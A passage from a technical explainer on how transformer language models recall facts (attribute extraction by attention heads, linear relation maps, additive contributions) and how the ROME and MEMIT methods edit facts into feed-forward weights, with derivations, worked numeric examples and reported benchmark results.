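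Most of the subject's contribution comes from its last token. In GPT-2 XL, Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the final position to all but one of the subject's tokens. The prediction usually held when the unblocked token was the last one. When it was an earlier one, the answer's probability typically fell by 50% to 100%. This fits the earlier finding that attributes accumulate at the last subject token.

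Knockout can miss indirect routes. If "located" gets information from "Needle" in layer 8 and "of" gets it from "located" in layer 25, blocking the direct connection between "Needle" and "of" doesn't stop it. Geva and colleagues acknowledge such leakage, and blocking several layers at once reduces it but doesn't rule it out. A large drop in the answer's probability still shows that the direct route matters, but when the drop is small, the model may still rely on subject information that arrives indirectly.

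### What the heads deliver

To find out what arrives at "of", Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the output of each attention layer there. They counted an extraction event when the top word matched the model's final prediction:

$$\arg\max\big(a_N^{(l)} W_U\big) = \arg\max\big(x_N^{(L)} W_U\big)$$

Here $N$ is the final position, $L$ is the last layer, and $a_N^{(l)}$ is the sum of the outputs of all heads in layer $l$. For the Space Needle, an event occurs when a single attention layer, on its own, ranks "Seattle" above every other word. The table gives the share of prompts with an event in at least one layer.

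| Output examined at the final position | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, nothing blocked | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Attention, subject blocked | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Attention, all non-subject positions blocked | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| Attention, only last subject token and final position visible | 44.4% | 34.8% |
| Feed-forward layers | 31.3% | 41% |

Events occurred mostly in the upper layers, where blocking attention to the subject also did the most damage. This suggests that the information passed to the final position in these layers is often the attribute itself. The events that remain when the subject is blocked could come from indirect routes, or from relations that make one answer likely regardless of the subject.

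An extraction event counts only when a layer ranks the answer first. If four attention layers each rank "Seattle" second, the model may well answer "Seattle" without any extraction event. The measure also inherits the weaknesses of the logit lens. For about 32% of prompts in GPT-2 XL, no attention layer produced an event, even though the model answered correctly. Including events in feed-forward layers lowers this share, but the published figures imply that more than a fifth of the prompts had no event of either kind.

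Extraction events also depend on enrichment. In the test described earlier, which gave later attention layers a subject vector from an early layer, the share of GPT-2 XL prompts with an event fell by up to half. Knockout alone can't show this dependence, because blocking the subject would also have damaged the answer if the heads needed only the landmark's name and retrieved the city from their own weights. In that case, however, an early vector that already identified the landmark should have worked as well as a late one.

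The test has two weaknesses. At the lowest layers, the vector at "Needle" may not yet contain the rest of the name, so some of the drop may occur because the vector doesn't identify the subject, not because it lacks the attributes. An early vector may also attract less attention, so a head could fail for that reason rather than because it copies the wrong content. Still, the subject clearly depends more on processing than the other words do, since patching early vectors at the non-subject positions had a weaker effect. Most of the necessary processing at those positions happened in the first layer. An event occurred in 5% of prompts when those positions had their raw embeddings and in 59% when they had their vectors after one layer.

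### Do heads copy the city or look it up?

A head that reads "Seattle" at the token "Needle" and writes it at the final token, "of", only copies the attribute. A head could also store the link between the landmark and the city in its own weights.

At extraction events in GPT-2 XL, the attribute ranked first in the attention output, but its average rank at the subject under the logit lens was 999.5 in a vocabulary of about 50,000. The heads therefore didn't only copy the most prominent word at the subject, but promoted the attribute over many others. However, a few very poor ranks can heavily affect an average. The subject's vector may also encode Seattle in a direction that $W_U$ doesn't map to "Seattle", and the OV path may convert it into one that $W_U$ does. In that case, the heads would still be copying the attribute, but changing its encoding.

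Geva and colleagues then looked for facts in the heads' weights. They passed the embedding of a single subject token, before any layer had processed it, through each head's OV path and listed the ten words the head promoted most. For 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, they found a head whose top ten words included the attribute for at least one of the subject's tokens. In GPT-2 XL, these mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. Seven heads extracted the attribute for at least a tenth of all prompts, and their weights contained hundreds of pairs such as Chicago and Illinois.

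Some of these mappings express facts about the subject, such as "iPod" to "Apple". Others are guesses from the form of a name. One head maps "van" to "Amsterdam", which happens to be right for the theologian Philippus van Limborch but would be the same for any other name containing "van". The method also handles only one token at a time, so it can't find an entry for the Space Needle, though one could exist in a form that responds only to the enriched vector. The result does show that heads have some associations of their own, which would remain after a change to a feed-forward layer.

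Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) examined one such head in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*. They used 225 prompts to ask GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each, for the capitals of 15 countries. Head 8 in layer 9 (L9H8) had one of the two largest positive effects on the answer. It attended mainly to the country, and the more it did so, the more its output pointed towards the country's name. Its OV path also ranked correct capitals among its top five words, in some cases even when given only the country's embedding. L9H8 therefore both copies the country's name and promotes its capital, for example "France" and "Paris".

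At the final position, the country was still more probable than the capital under the logit lens after layer 9. The order reversed only after layer 10's feed-forward layer. When Lv and colleagues applied the lens to that feed-forward layer's output alone, the reversal wasn't visible, because both words had a probability of about zero. The output was almost at right angles to both words' vectors, but it added slightly more to the capital's score than to the country's, which was enough to reverse the order.

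Lv and colleagues approximated the feed-forward layer's output as a weighted sum of the head outputs, the incoming residual stream and a constant vector. Within the plane of the country's and capital's output vectors, the constant pointed almost exactly from the country towards the capital, with a cosine similarity of 0.946. Because the constant is the same for every country, it can only favour capitals over countries in general. The choice of Paris rather than Rome has to come from another source, such as the partial mapping in L9H8. The regression therefore suggests a more modest role for the layer than the one Lv and colleagues describe, in which it applies a function that turns a country into its capital.

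### Approximating the whole route with a linear map

Individual heads are hard to interpret, but the complete route from "Needle" to the last vector at "of" may be simple. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, treated it as a function $F$ that takes the subject's vector $s$ to the final vector $o$ for a fixed relation. For each relation they approximated $F$ by

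$$F(s) \approx \beta W s + b$$

The matrix $W$ is the average Jacobian of $F$ over eight example subjects. A Jacobian measures how much each entry of the output changes when each entry of the input changes slightly. The vector $b$ is the average of $F(s_i) - W s_i over the same examples. The scaling factor $\beta$ is needed because $W$ underestimates how much the output changes. If the approximation is good, a map built from eight other landmarks should send the Space Needle to "Seattle".

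In GPT-J, the map's top word matched the model's for more than 60% of subjects in almost half of the 47 relations. Matches were much rarer when Hernandez and colleagues built the map from the subject's bare embedding, which is further evidence that extraction depends on enrichment. For other relations, such as a company's chief executive, the model gave correct answers that no map of this kind reproduced.

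Each head's OV path is linear, but the map also covers the later feed-forward layers, which are nonlinear. A good fit therefore means that these layers behave roughly linearly over the range of typical subjects. It doesn't identify the heads involved. Ravfogel and colleagues fitted linear maps directly to the answer's row in the output matrix and succeeded, although Hernandez and colleagues had reported failure with that target. They credit their success to larger training sets and a different training objective, so some apparent failures of linearity may be failures of the fitting method.

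Hernandez and colleagues also ran the map backwards. To make the model answer as it would for another subject, they computed the required change at the first subject as

$$\Delta s = W^{-1}(o' - o)$$

where $o'$ is the final vector for the other subject, and added it to the first subject's vector. (In practice they used an approximate inverse that drops the weakest directions of $W$.) With the Eiffel Tower as the other subject, $\Delta s$ would be the change at "Needle" that should produce "Paris". They found that such changes could control the model's output. This is an edit to one run of the model and leaves the weights alone, but it suggests that for well-behaved relations the right vector at the subject is enough to redirect the answer.

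How well a linear map works for a relation may depend more on the subject than on the relation. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on the newer OLMo-3-7B. The map matched the model on the capital city for 87.5% of countries, but on the father's name for only 7.5% of people. They chose the layer and $\beta$ using the same subjects they scored, so both figures may be somewhat high. They then built a second readout that didn't use the relation, by averaging the Jacobians for other entities of the same type in the prompt "{} is known for" and applying the result to the subject's vector. The higher this readout ranked the model's eventual answers for a relation, the better the linear map for that relation tended to work, with a rank correlation of 0.74 over 28 relations.

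On this account, extraction is simple when enrichment has already made the attribute prominent, so "Seattle" should be easier to read from the Space Needle's vector than the name of its architect. Maps from landmarks to continents fitted better than expected from the readout, probably because there are so few continents. A high match rate for a relation with few possible answers is therefore weak evidence about extraction.

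The maps may also be less specific than their names suggest. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) heavily compressed a collection of them with no significant loss in accuracy. They then applied each map to the subjects of every other relation and concluded that the maps extract coarse properties shared by many relations. A map from landmarks to their cities may therefore work partly as a general map from things to places.

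### Adding up partial contributions

In the extraction described so far, the heads use the relation to select one attribute from the subject. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) proposed in *Summing Up The Facts* that several components instead promote overlapping sets of words, and the right answer scores highest because it belongs to every set. They studied 106 prompts with ten relations, mainly in Pythia-2.8b.

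Because a head's output is a sum over positions, its contribution to the score of a word $w$ also splits by position:

$$\text{contribution of position } j = \alpha_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O W_U[w]$$

Here $W_U[w]$ is the output matrix's column for that word, and we again treat normalization as a fixed scaling. For each head, Chughtai and colleagues compared the part from the subject's tokens with the part from the relation's tokens.

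In subject heads, the subject contributes more than ten times as much to the correct answer's score as the relation does. These heads promote attributes of the subject whether or not the prompt asks for them. When the prompt asked for Michael Jordan's country, one subject head still promoted "basketball". In relation heads, the ratio is reversed. They attend to words such as "country of" and promote many countries, largely regardless of the subject. The remaining heads are mixed, with substantial contributions from both the subject and the relation. The feed-forward layers at the final position promote many words of the requested type without favouring the correct one, much as the layer 10 constant did in GPT-2 small.

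Chughtai and colleagues found that subject heads supplied 18% of the answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and the feed-forward layers 30%, excluding several components that worked against the answer. They also removed each group's direct contribution in turn. For prompts that asked which country a landmark is in, this raised the average loss (the negative logarithm of the answer's probability) from 0.51 to about 1.8 without the subject heads, 4.1 without the relation heads, 2.4 without the mixed heads and 1.6 without the feed-forward layers. The balance differed by relation. For questions about an athlete's sport, removing the subject heads raised the loss by only 17%.

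A small example with invented numbers shows how the sum can be right when every part is wrong. Suppose only four words compete to complete "The Space Needle is located in the city of":

| Component | Seattle | America | Paris | Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixed heads | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Relation heads | 1.5 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Feed-forward layers at "of" | 1.5 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
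| **Sum** | **7.0** | **4.9** | **5.0** | **4.3** |

The subject and mixed heads score "America" highest, which fits the Space Needle but is not a city. The relation heads and the feed-forward layers score "Paris" highest, which is the wrong city. "Seattle" does not have the top score in any row, but it has the highest total by two points, which the softmax converts to a probability of about 75%. The example exaggerates how weak each part is, because mixed heads in the real model often score the right answer highest. Still, the runners-up in Pythia-2.8b are much as the additive account predicts. After "The Colosseum is in the country of", the model ranked Italy first, Albania second and Rome, which isn't a country, third.

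This mechanism would explain some of the prompts without extraction events, since no single layer has to rank the answer first. It also limits what an edit has to change. In the example, a new vector at "Needle" could change the subject heads' output and part of the mixed heads' output. The other two rows could stay the same, because they already support "Paris" as much as any other city.

### How strict is the sequence?

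Geva and colleagues describe the relation as a query. In "The Space Needle is located in the city of", the vector at "of" receives information from "located in the city" and then determines which attribute the heads extract from "Needle". Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of heads that clearly worked this way. One, in layer 17 of Pythia-2.8b, attended more to the subject when the requested attribute was a city or country. Many subject heads attended strongly to the subject regardless of the relation.

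The knockout results fit both accounts. Blocking the relation could lower the answer's probability because the heads lack the information they need to select the right attribute, or because the "of" position no longer receives the contributions that raise the scores of all cities. The relation arrives early, which is necessary if it works as a query but not if the contributions only have to add up by the last layer. Differences between models probably do not explain the disagreement, because Chughtai and colleagues found the same types of head in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the two models that Geva and colleagues had studied. However, Chughtai and colleagues used a small dataset, and they acknowledge that the way they separate mixed heads from other types is somewhat arbitrary.

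Subject information doesn't always travel directly to the final position. In Pythia-6.9b, a head in layer 26 promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham, even though it attended only to the relation's tokens. When Chughtai and colleagues blocked attention from those tokens to the subject, the head promoted the same set of sports for every athlete. Earlier heads must have copied the sport, or something that implies it, from the athlete's name to the relation's tokens. A knockout between the subject and the final position can't detect this indirect route.

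After the attribute reaches the final position, its score can still fall. Lv and colleagues found that the last layer of GPT-2 small lowers the probability of the correct capital, partly by raising the scores of common words such as "and". When they suppressed this effect, the capital's average probability rose from 5.53% to 25.93%.

There is stronger evidence that extraction depends on enrichment than that the two happen in strict order. Attention heads and linear maps both extract the attribute less well from early-layer subject vectors. But extraction is spread over several layers and sometimes passes through other words, and feed-forward layers contribute again at the final position. A "stage" is therefore best understood as a kind of work that the model does mostly in one range of layers, and these ranges can overlap.

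Tests on newer models support the main route more than the details. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) repeated the knockout with English and non-English prompts and a narrower definition of the relation's tokens. In both sets of prompts, blocking either the subject or the relation in layers 10 to 20 caused large drops. This supports the transfer, but the relation had no separate, earlier range of layers. The survey by Choe and colleagues focused on the last subject token, so it does not show whether extraction differs in Qwen models.

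The heads' roles are harder to separate when a question has several correct answers. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studied such questions, where a model has to recall new answers and avoid repeating those it has already given. Averaged over the study's models and datasets, most heads contributed moderately to both tasks, so the same heads that promote some words also suppress others. This suppression can't be observed with single-answer prompts such as the one about the Space Needle.

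## How ROME writes a new fact into one feed-forward layer

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) acts on the first stage, enrichment. It changes the second matrix of one feed-forward layer so that, at the token "Needle", the layer outputs a vector that leads the rest of the model to answer "Paris". Guided by causal tracing, Meng and colleagues chose layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, counting from 0. They compute a key that identifies the Space Needle, search for a value that produces "Paris", and then solve for a new matrix that returns this value for this key.

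### The key

The key $k_*$ is the layer's hidden activation at "Needle", the 6,400 numbers that the second matrix takes as input. It varies a little with context, because "Needle" can attend to whatever comes before it. "Last summer we visited the Space Needle" gives a slightly different key from "The Space Needle". To get a key that works in many contexts, Meng and colleagues let the model generate short random texts $x_j$, put each in front of the subject $s$, and average the activations:

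$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

The paper's main text describes 50 prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens, but its implementation appendix describes 20, half of them 5 tokens long and half 10.

Text after the subject can't affect the key, so the edited layer returns the same new value whichever relation follows. The relation being edited affects only which value ROME writes.

### The value

The value $v_*$ is the vector of 1,600 numbers that the layer should write at "Needle". Meng and colleagues find it by gradient descent with all the weights frozen. They overwrite the layer's output at "Needle" with a trial vector $z$, run the remaining layers as usual, and adjust $z$ to lower this loss:

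$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_{z}\big(\text{Paris} \mid x_j + p\big) \;+\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{z}(\cdot \mid p')\,\big\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

Here $P_z$ is the model's prediction with $z$ in place, $P$ is its normal prediction, and $p$ is the prompt about the city, again with random prefixes. The first term falls as "Paris" becomes more likely. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes changes in the model's prediction on a different prompt, $p'$ = "The Space Needle is a". If the unedited model continues this prompt with "tower" or "landmark", the edited one should too. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The search takes at most 20 steps, and a whole edit takes about two seconds on one graphics card.

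The penalty helps, but an edit can still change the subject's identity, which Meng and colleagues call essence drift. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL generated text saying that Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office.

The gradient reaches $z$ through the 29 frozen layers above layer 18, so the search fits $v_*$ to what the later attention heads read and how the later feed-forward layers respond. No term in the loss compares $z$ with the vectors that layer 18 writes for buildings that are in Paris. Any vector that makes "Paris" likely at the end is acceptable, including one that changes how much attention "Needle" receives. A successful edit therefore shows that later layers can turn a vector at this point into "Paris", but not that layer 18 had stored "Seattle" or that $v_*$ resembles what the model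 would have learned from text about a Parisian Space Needle.

### The least-squares problem

It remains to change the matrix $W$ so that $k_*$ returns $v_*$ and other keys return roughly what they did before. Put all the existing keys side by side as the columns of a matrix $K$ and their values as the columns of $V$. ROME then solves

$$\min_{W'} \|W'K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W'k_* = v_*$$

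Meng and colleagues assume that the original $W$ is already the best solution without the constraint, which means that $WKK^{\top} = VK^{\top}$. Write $C$ for $KK^{\top}$. Adding the constraint with a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$ gives $W'C = VK^{\top} + \Lambda k_*^{\top}$. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves $(W' - W)C = \Lambda k_*^{\top}$, and since $C$ is symmetric,

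$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Substituting $W'$ into the constraint gives the expression for $\Lambda$. The update is called "rank-one" because it is the product of one column and one row. It can change all of the matrix's roughly ten million entries, but only the 8,000 numbers in that column and row determine those changes.

Training a language model doesn't solve this least-squares problem, but the assumption about $W$ still holds if we define $V$ as the layer's current outputs for the keys in $K$. $W$ then fits perfectly by definition, and the problem becomes inserting the new pair with the smallest total change to those outputs.

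The matrix $C$ records which hidden units tend to be active, and which are active together. The full set of keys that matter to GPT-2 XL is unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from 100,000 activations on Wikipedia text. (Multiplying $C$ by a constant leaves the update unchanged.) The inverse of $C$ shifts the update away from directions that ordinary text uses heavily and towards features of the Space Needle's key that are otherwise rare. The sample includes every token, commas as well as names, so it protects average text. Other Seattle landmarks make up very little of the sample, although they are the subjects an edit is most likely to disturb.

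### A two-dimensional example

Suppose keys and values have only two entries, and take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad C = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad k_* = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad v_* = \begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}$$

This $C$ is what we get if the model has used the key $(1,0)$ four times and $(0,1)$ once. The edited key now returns $Wk_* = (1,1)$, so its output has to change by $(0,2)$. Next, $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25, 1)$, and its product with $k_*$ is 1.25. Therefore $\Lambda = (0,2)/1.25 = (0, 1.6)$, and the update is

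$$\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0.4&1.6\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.4&2.6\end{pmatrix}$$

The edited key returns $(1,\ 0.4+2.6) = (1,3)$, as required. The common key $(1,0)$ used to return itself and now returns $(1, 0.4)$, a shift 20% as large as the one made for $k_*$. The rare key $(0,1)$ now returns $(0, 2.6)$, a shift 80% as large.

Without $C$, each key would have received 50%, and the squared disturbance summed over the five uses would have been $4 \times 1^2 + 1 \times 1^2 = 5$. With $C$, the sum is $4 \times 0.4^2 + 1 \times 1.6^2 = 3.2$. The formula lowers the total by shifting disturbance onto the key the model uses less.

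### How much other subjects change

The same calculation works for any other key $k$. The difference between its new and old output is

$$W'k - Wk = (v_* - Wk_*)\,g(k), \qquad g(k) = \frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The vector in front is the same for every key, so the edit pushes every subject in the same direction, by an amount $g(k)$ that depends on the key. For the edited key, $g$ is 1. It is 0 for keys that have no overlap with $k_*$ once we give common directions less weight, and it can be negative. In the example, the key $(4,-1)$ has $g = 0$, although it isn't at right angles to $k_*$ in the ordinary sense.

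For paraphrases, $g$ should be high. Rewording the part after "Needle" leaves the key unchanged, so the layer writes the same vector. Words in front of the name change the key, and $g$ then depends on how close the new key is to the average over random prefixes. For similar subjects, $g$ should be low. If another Seattle landmark has $g = 0.3$, the edit moves its vector 30% as far as the Space Needle's in the direction that makes later layers answer "Paris". The model still places that landmark in Seattle only if "Seattle" had a large enough lead over "Paris" before the edit. These goals conflict because one linear function has to give a high value to every way of mentioning the Space Needle and a low value to similar subjects.

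Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived the same coefficient for these overlaps and computed it for all pairs among 128 CounterFact subjects, in every layer of 11 models from GPT-2 small to Llama 2 13B. Most values were close to zero, but every layer had some pairs with substantial overlap. Within a model family, larger models generally had less overlap, and later layers had more than early ones.

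Their most striking pair is the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, with a coefficient above 0.95 in the first layer of four models and 1.00 in GPT-J. An edit there that made French one man's native language would do the same for the other. Spelling is a simpler explanation for such values than related knowledge, the explanation Hu and colleagues give. GPT-J's first feed-forward layer receives only the current token's embedding, so two names that end in the same token must have identical keys. This would also explain the coefficient of 1.00 in that layer for "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1", which come from rival companies. By the middle layers, where ROME usually edits, the key contains more of the whole name, so these cases are weak evidence about edits there.

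### Efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 CounterFact records, restoring the original weights between edits. They report three percentages, each based on a comparison between two words:

- The efficacy score is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one on the prompt used for the edit. For the Space Needle, "Paris" has to beat "Seattle".
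- The paraphrase score applies the same test to reworded prompts about the same subject.
- The neighbourhood score uses prompts about other subjects that share the old answer, such as other places in Seattle. Here "Seattle" has to remain more probable than "Paris".

The results for GPT-2 XL were:

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
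| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

The unedited model has a neighbourhood score of only 78.1 because it doesn't know every fact in the dataset, and ROME lowers that score by less than 3 points. Both kinds of fine-tuning do much worse than ROME on one of the last two columns. On 2,000 records in GPT-J, ROME scored 99.9, 99.1 and 78.9, lowering the neighbourhood score by about 4 points. The random prefixes help a little, since using the bare subject as the key lowered the harmonic mean of the three scores on GPT-2 XL from 89.2 to 86.1.

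Comparing the probabilities of two words is a lenient test, because "Paris" can beat "Seattle" without being the model's top choice. On average, though, the new word led the old one by 97.9 percentage points on the editing prompts and by 62.7 on paraphrases. The neighbourhood score can miss disturbances, because it changes only when the two words switch order. Its prompts also leave out the edited subject, so they can't detect damage that occurs when "Space Needle" appears elsewhere in the text.

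Fifteen volunteers compared text from models with 50 different edits. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact than text from the constrained fine-tuning. They also found ROME's text somewhat less fluent, a difference that mostly did not show up in the automatic measures.

### Mismatched keys in the released code

Later users of ROME found that a single edit occasionally destroyed the model, which from then on might only repeat one word. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found no reason for this in the mathematics and traced it to the released program. Where the derivation uses the averaged key $k_*$ throughout, the program used the key of the bare prompt, $k_o$, in two places:

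$$W'_{\text{code}} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_o)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_o}$$

Multiplying this matrix by $k_o$ gives exactly $v_*$, so the edit works on its own prompt and the usual tests don't reveal a problem. But the denominator now measures the overlap between two different keys, and if that overlap is close to zero, the update becomes very large and affects nearly everything the layer does.

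Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, independently identified the same mismatch and worked out when it does harm. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 9.60 for ordinary edits and 0.04 for those that broke the model. The worst of these harmful edits raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, from 69 to about 26,000. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the harmful edits had a one-token subject at the start of the prompt. The first token can attend only to itself, and its activations in these models are quite unlike those at later positions. Adding a prefix moves the subject out of first position, so $k_*$ and $k_o$ are almost completely different. A subject such as "Space Needle" would avoid this problem, because its last token is never the first in the prompt.

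Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B avoid this failure because their tokenizers put a special marker before the text. When Yang and colleagues removed the marker, these models collapsed too. Llama 2 7B also had 21 harmful cases of another kind, in which the subject ends in a full stop, and their cause is still unknown.

Using the averaged key everywhere prevents the collapse, but the repaired edit often fails on the prompts that used to cause it. Its efficacy on those prompts is only 5% in GPT-2 XL. The edit fails because the near-zero overlap that used to be the denominator is now the numerator of $g(k_o)$, so the bare prompt receives almost none of the change. When Yang and colleagues put a random prefix before the test prompt, efficacy rose to 100%.

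Gupta and colleagues tried two repairs on GPT-J. One, r-ROME, uses the averaged key throughout, and the other, p-ROME, uses the bare key throughout. They made 5,000 edits, first each on a fresh copy of the model and then one after another on the same copy:

| Version | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code, separate edits | 99.9 | 96.3 | 75.8 |
| r-ROME, separate edits | 99.7 | 99.1 | 80.6 |
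| p-ROME, separate edits | 99.9 | 97.0 | 80.0 |
| Original code, 5,000 in sequence | 62.4 | 59.1 | 52.1 |
| r-ROME, 5,000 in sequence | 97.9 | 96.2 | 59.5 |
| p-ROME, 5,000 in sequence | 99.9 | 94.1 | 52.6 |

The flaw has little effect on separate edits, and repairing it did not clearly improve results in GPT-2 XL, so the published single-edit results remain valid. It matters much more in a long sequence of edits, because one harmful edit ruins the model for all the others.

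### Many edits in the same weights

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which inserts thousands of facts at once and spreads them over several feed-forward layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. For each fact, it first finds a vector that produces the new answer when it replaces the residual stream at the last subject token after layer 8. It then updates the layers from the bottom up, at each step dividing the change still missing equally among the layers left. Within a layer, the update is $\Delta = RK_1^{\top}(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$, where the columns of $K_1$ are the new keys, those of $R$ are the required changes in output, and $C_0$ is the covariance of old keys times a constant that sets their weight. MEMIT balances errors on new facts against errors on old ones, so a key need not return its new value exactly, as it must in ROME. For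 one edit in one layer, this amounts to ROME's update scaled down; in the two-dimensional example, with $C_0 = C$, the edited key would receive 56% of the change. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9 for efficacy, 88.6 for paraphrases and 73.7 for the neighbourhood, while ROME, applied one fact at a time, scored about 50 on all three. In GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, MEMIT scored 97.2, 82.2 and 70.8.

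ROME's poor showing in that comparison is probably due in part to the mismatched keys, which came to light only later. But r-ROME's neighbourhood score still fell from 80.6 to 59.5 over 5,000 sequential edits, so the repair doesn't solve the whole problem. Spillover accumulates. After $n$ edits, the output for an untouched key $k$ has moved by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i(k)\,(v_i - W_{i-1}k_i)$$

where $g_i$ is the coefficient for the $i$th edit and $W_{i-1}$ is the matrix just before it. Hu and colleagues call the overlap between keys the fundamental reason why long sequences of edits fail. The slow decline under r-ROME fits that account. The sudden collapses had a different cause, a division by almost zero.

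AlphaEdit, a more recent method, tries to remove the overlap by projecting each update onto directions in which a sample of preserved keys has almost no component, which makes $g$ practically zero for those keys. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran it with 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. Efficacy was above 99% in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, but their neighbourhood scores fell from 78.1 to 66.1, 83.4 to 75.7 and 89.5 to 69.0 respectively. The guarantee covers only keys like those in the sample, and the keys of neighbouring subjects evidently have components in the directions used for the updates. In longer runs, performance held up to 3,000 edits and deteriorated after about 5,000.

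## How the written change reaches the output

After a ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, layer 18 adds a different vector at "Needle", but the model predicts the next word at "of", six positions later. The edit therefore succeeds only if the 29 unchanged layers above layer 18 turn the new vector into a high score for "Paris".

### What happens at the subject token

Write $\delta$ for the difference between layer 18's new output at "Needle" and its old one. Layers only add to the residual stream, so $\delta$ stays there, joined by whatever changes it causes higher up:

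$$\Delta x_3^{(l)} = \delta + \sum_{r=19}^{l}\left(\Delta a_3^{(r)} + \Delta m_3^{(r)}\right)$$

The sum contains the changes in the outputs of later attention and feed-forward layers at the same token. These layers keep their old weights but receive a new input, so they may add more attributes that fit Paris or write something that partly cancels $\delta$. ROME's search for the value vector already accounts for both effects.

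Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, observed such follow-on changes in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 26 layers. They used MEMIT to change the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome and compared the model before and after with a cross-layer transcoder. This auxiliary network approximates the feed-forward layers with a large set of features, of which only a few are active at once and each ideally stands for one recognisable idea. New features appeared at the last subject token in layers 7 to 10, within the band MEMIT had edited (layers 3 to 10). But one of the most strongly affected features at the subject, which promoted "Italy", was in layer 17. MEMIT had not edited that layer, so it was presumably responding to what the edited layers had written. Enrichment seems to continue from the edited city much as it would from an unedited one.

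More new features appeared in the late layers at the final position. The top-ranked one responds to text such as "in Rome, Italy", and others to Caesar and the legions, to Romulus and Remus, and to rival popes. To test whether the new features matter, Friedman and Song switched on the top 5% of them in the unedited model for 24 CounterFact edits. This raised the new answer's score by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for an equal number of features chosen only for their influence on the output. But they could amplify the features up to eight times, so the test is better evidence of the direction of the features' effect than of how much they contribute to a normal edit.

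The transcoder also works less well after the edit, because it imitates the feed-forward layers of the original model. Over 20 edits, a score for how much of the computation its features account for fell by a median of about 0.3 on the edited prompts but hardly changed on prompts about other subjects. The features therefore miss part of what the edit does. Friedman and Song tried fine-tuning the transcoder on the edited model, but this did not restore the score, so they used the original version throughout.

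Layer normalization can also weaken the old attribute. If $\delta$ makes the vector at "Needle" much longer, the rescaling shrinks everything that was already in the vector, including any information about Seattle. This can happen even if $\delta$ contains nothing that cancels that information.

### New content or more attention?

The first heads that can read the change at "of" are in layer 19. Each of them may copy new content from "Needle", attend to it more or less strongly, or do both. To separate the two effects, let $\alpha$ be the head's attention weight on "Needle" and let $s$ be the score of the content it reads there:

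$$s = x_3 W_V W_O\,\big(W_U[\text{Paris}] - W_U[\text{Seattle}]\big)$$

A positive $s$ favours Paris and a negative one Seattle. With the normalization factor held fixed, "Needle" contributes $\alpha s$ to the lead of Paris over Seattle. If the edit changes the weight to $\alpha'$ and the content score to $s'$, the contribution changes by

$$\alpha' s' - \alpha s = \underbrace{\alpha\,(s'-s)}_{\text{content}} + \underbrace{(\alpha'-\alpha)\,s}_{\text{weight}} + \underbrace{(\alpha'-\alpha)(s'-s)}_{\text{both}}$$

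The content term is the old attention weight times the new content and belongs to the OV path. The weight term is the extra attention times the old content and belongs to the QK path. The last term is nonzero only if both the attention weight and the content change.

Suppose a head gives "Needle" an attention weight of 0.5, and the content at that token scores −2, which favours Seattle. All other tokens score 0. The edit adds 5 to that content score and raises the weight to 0.75.

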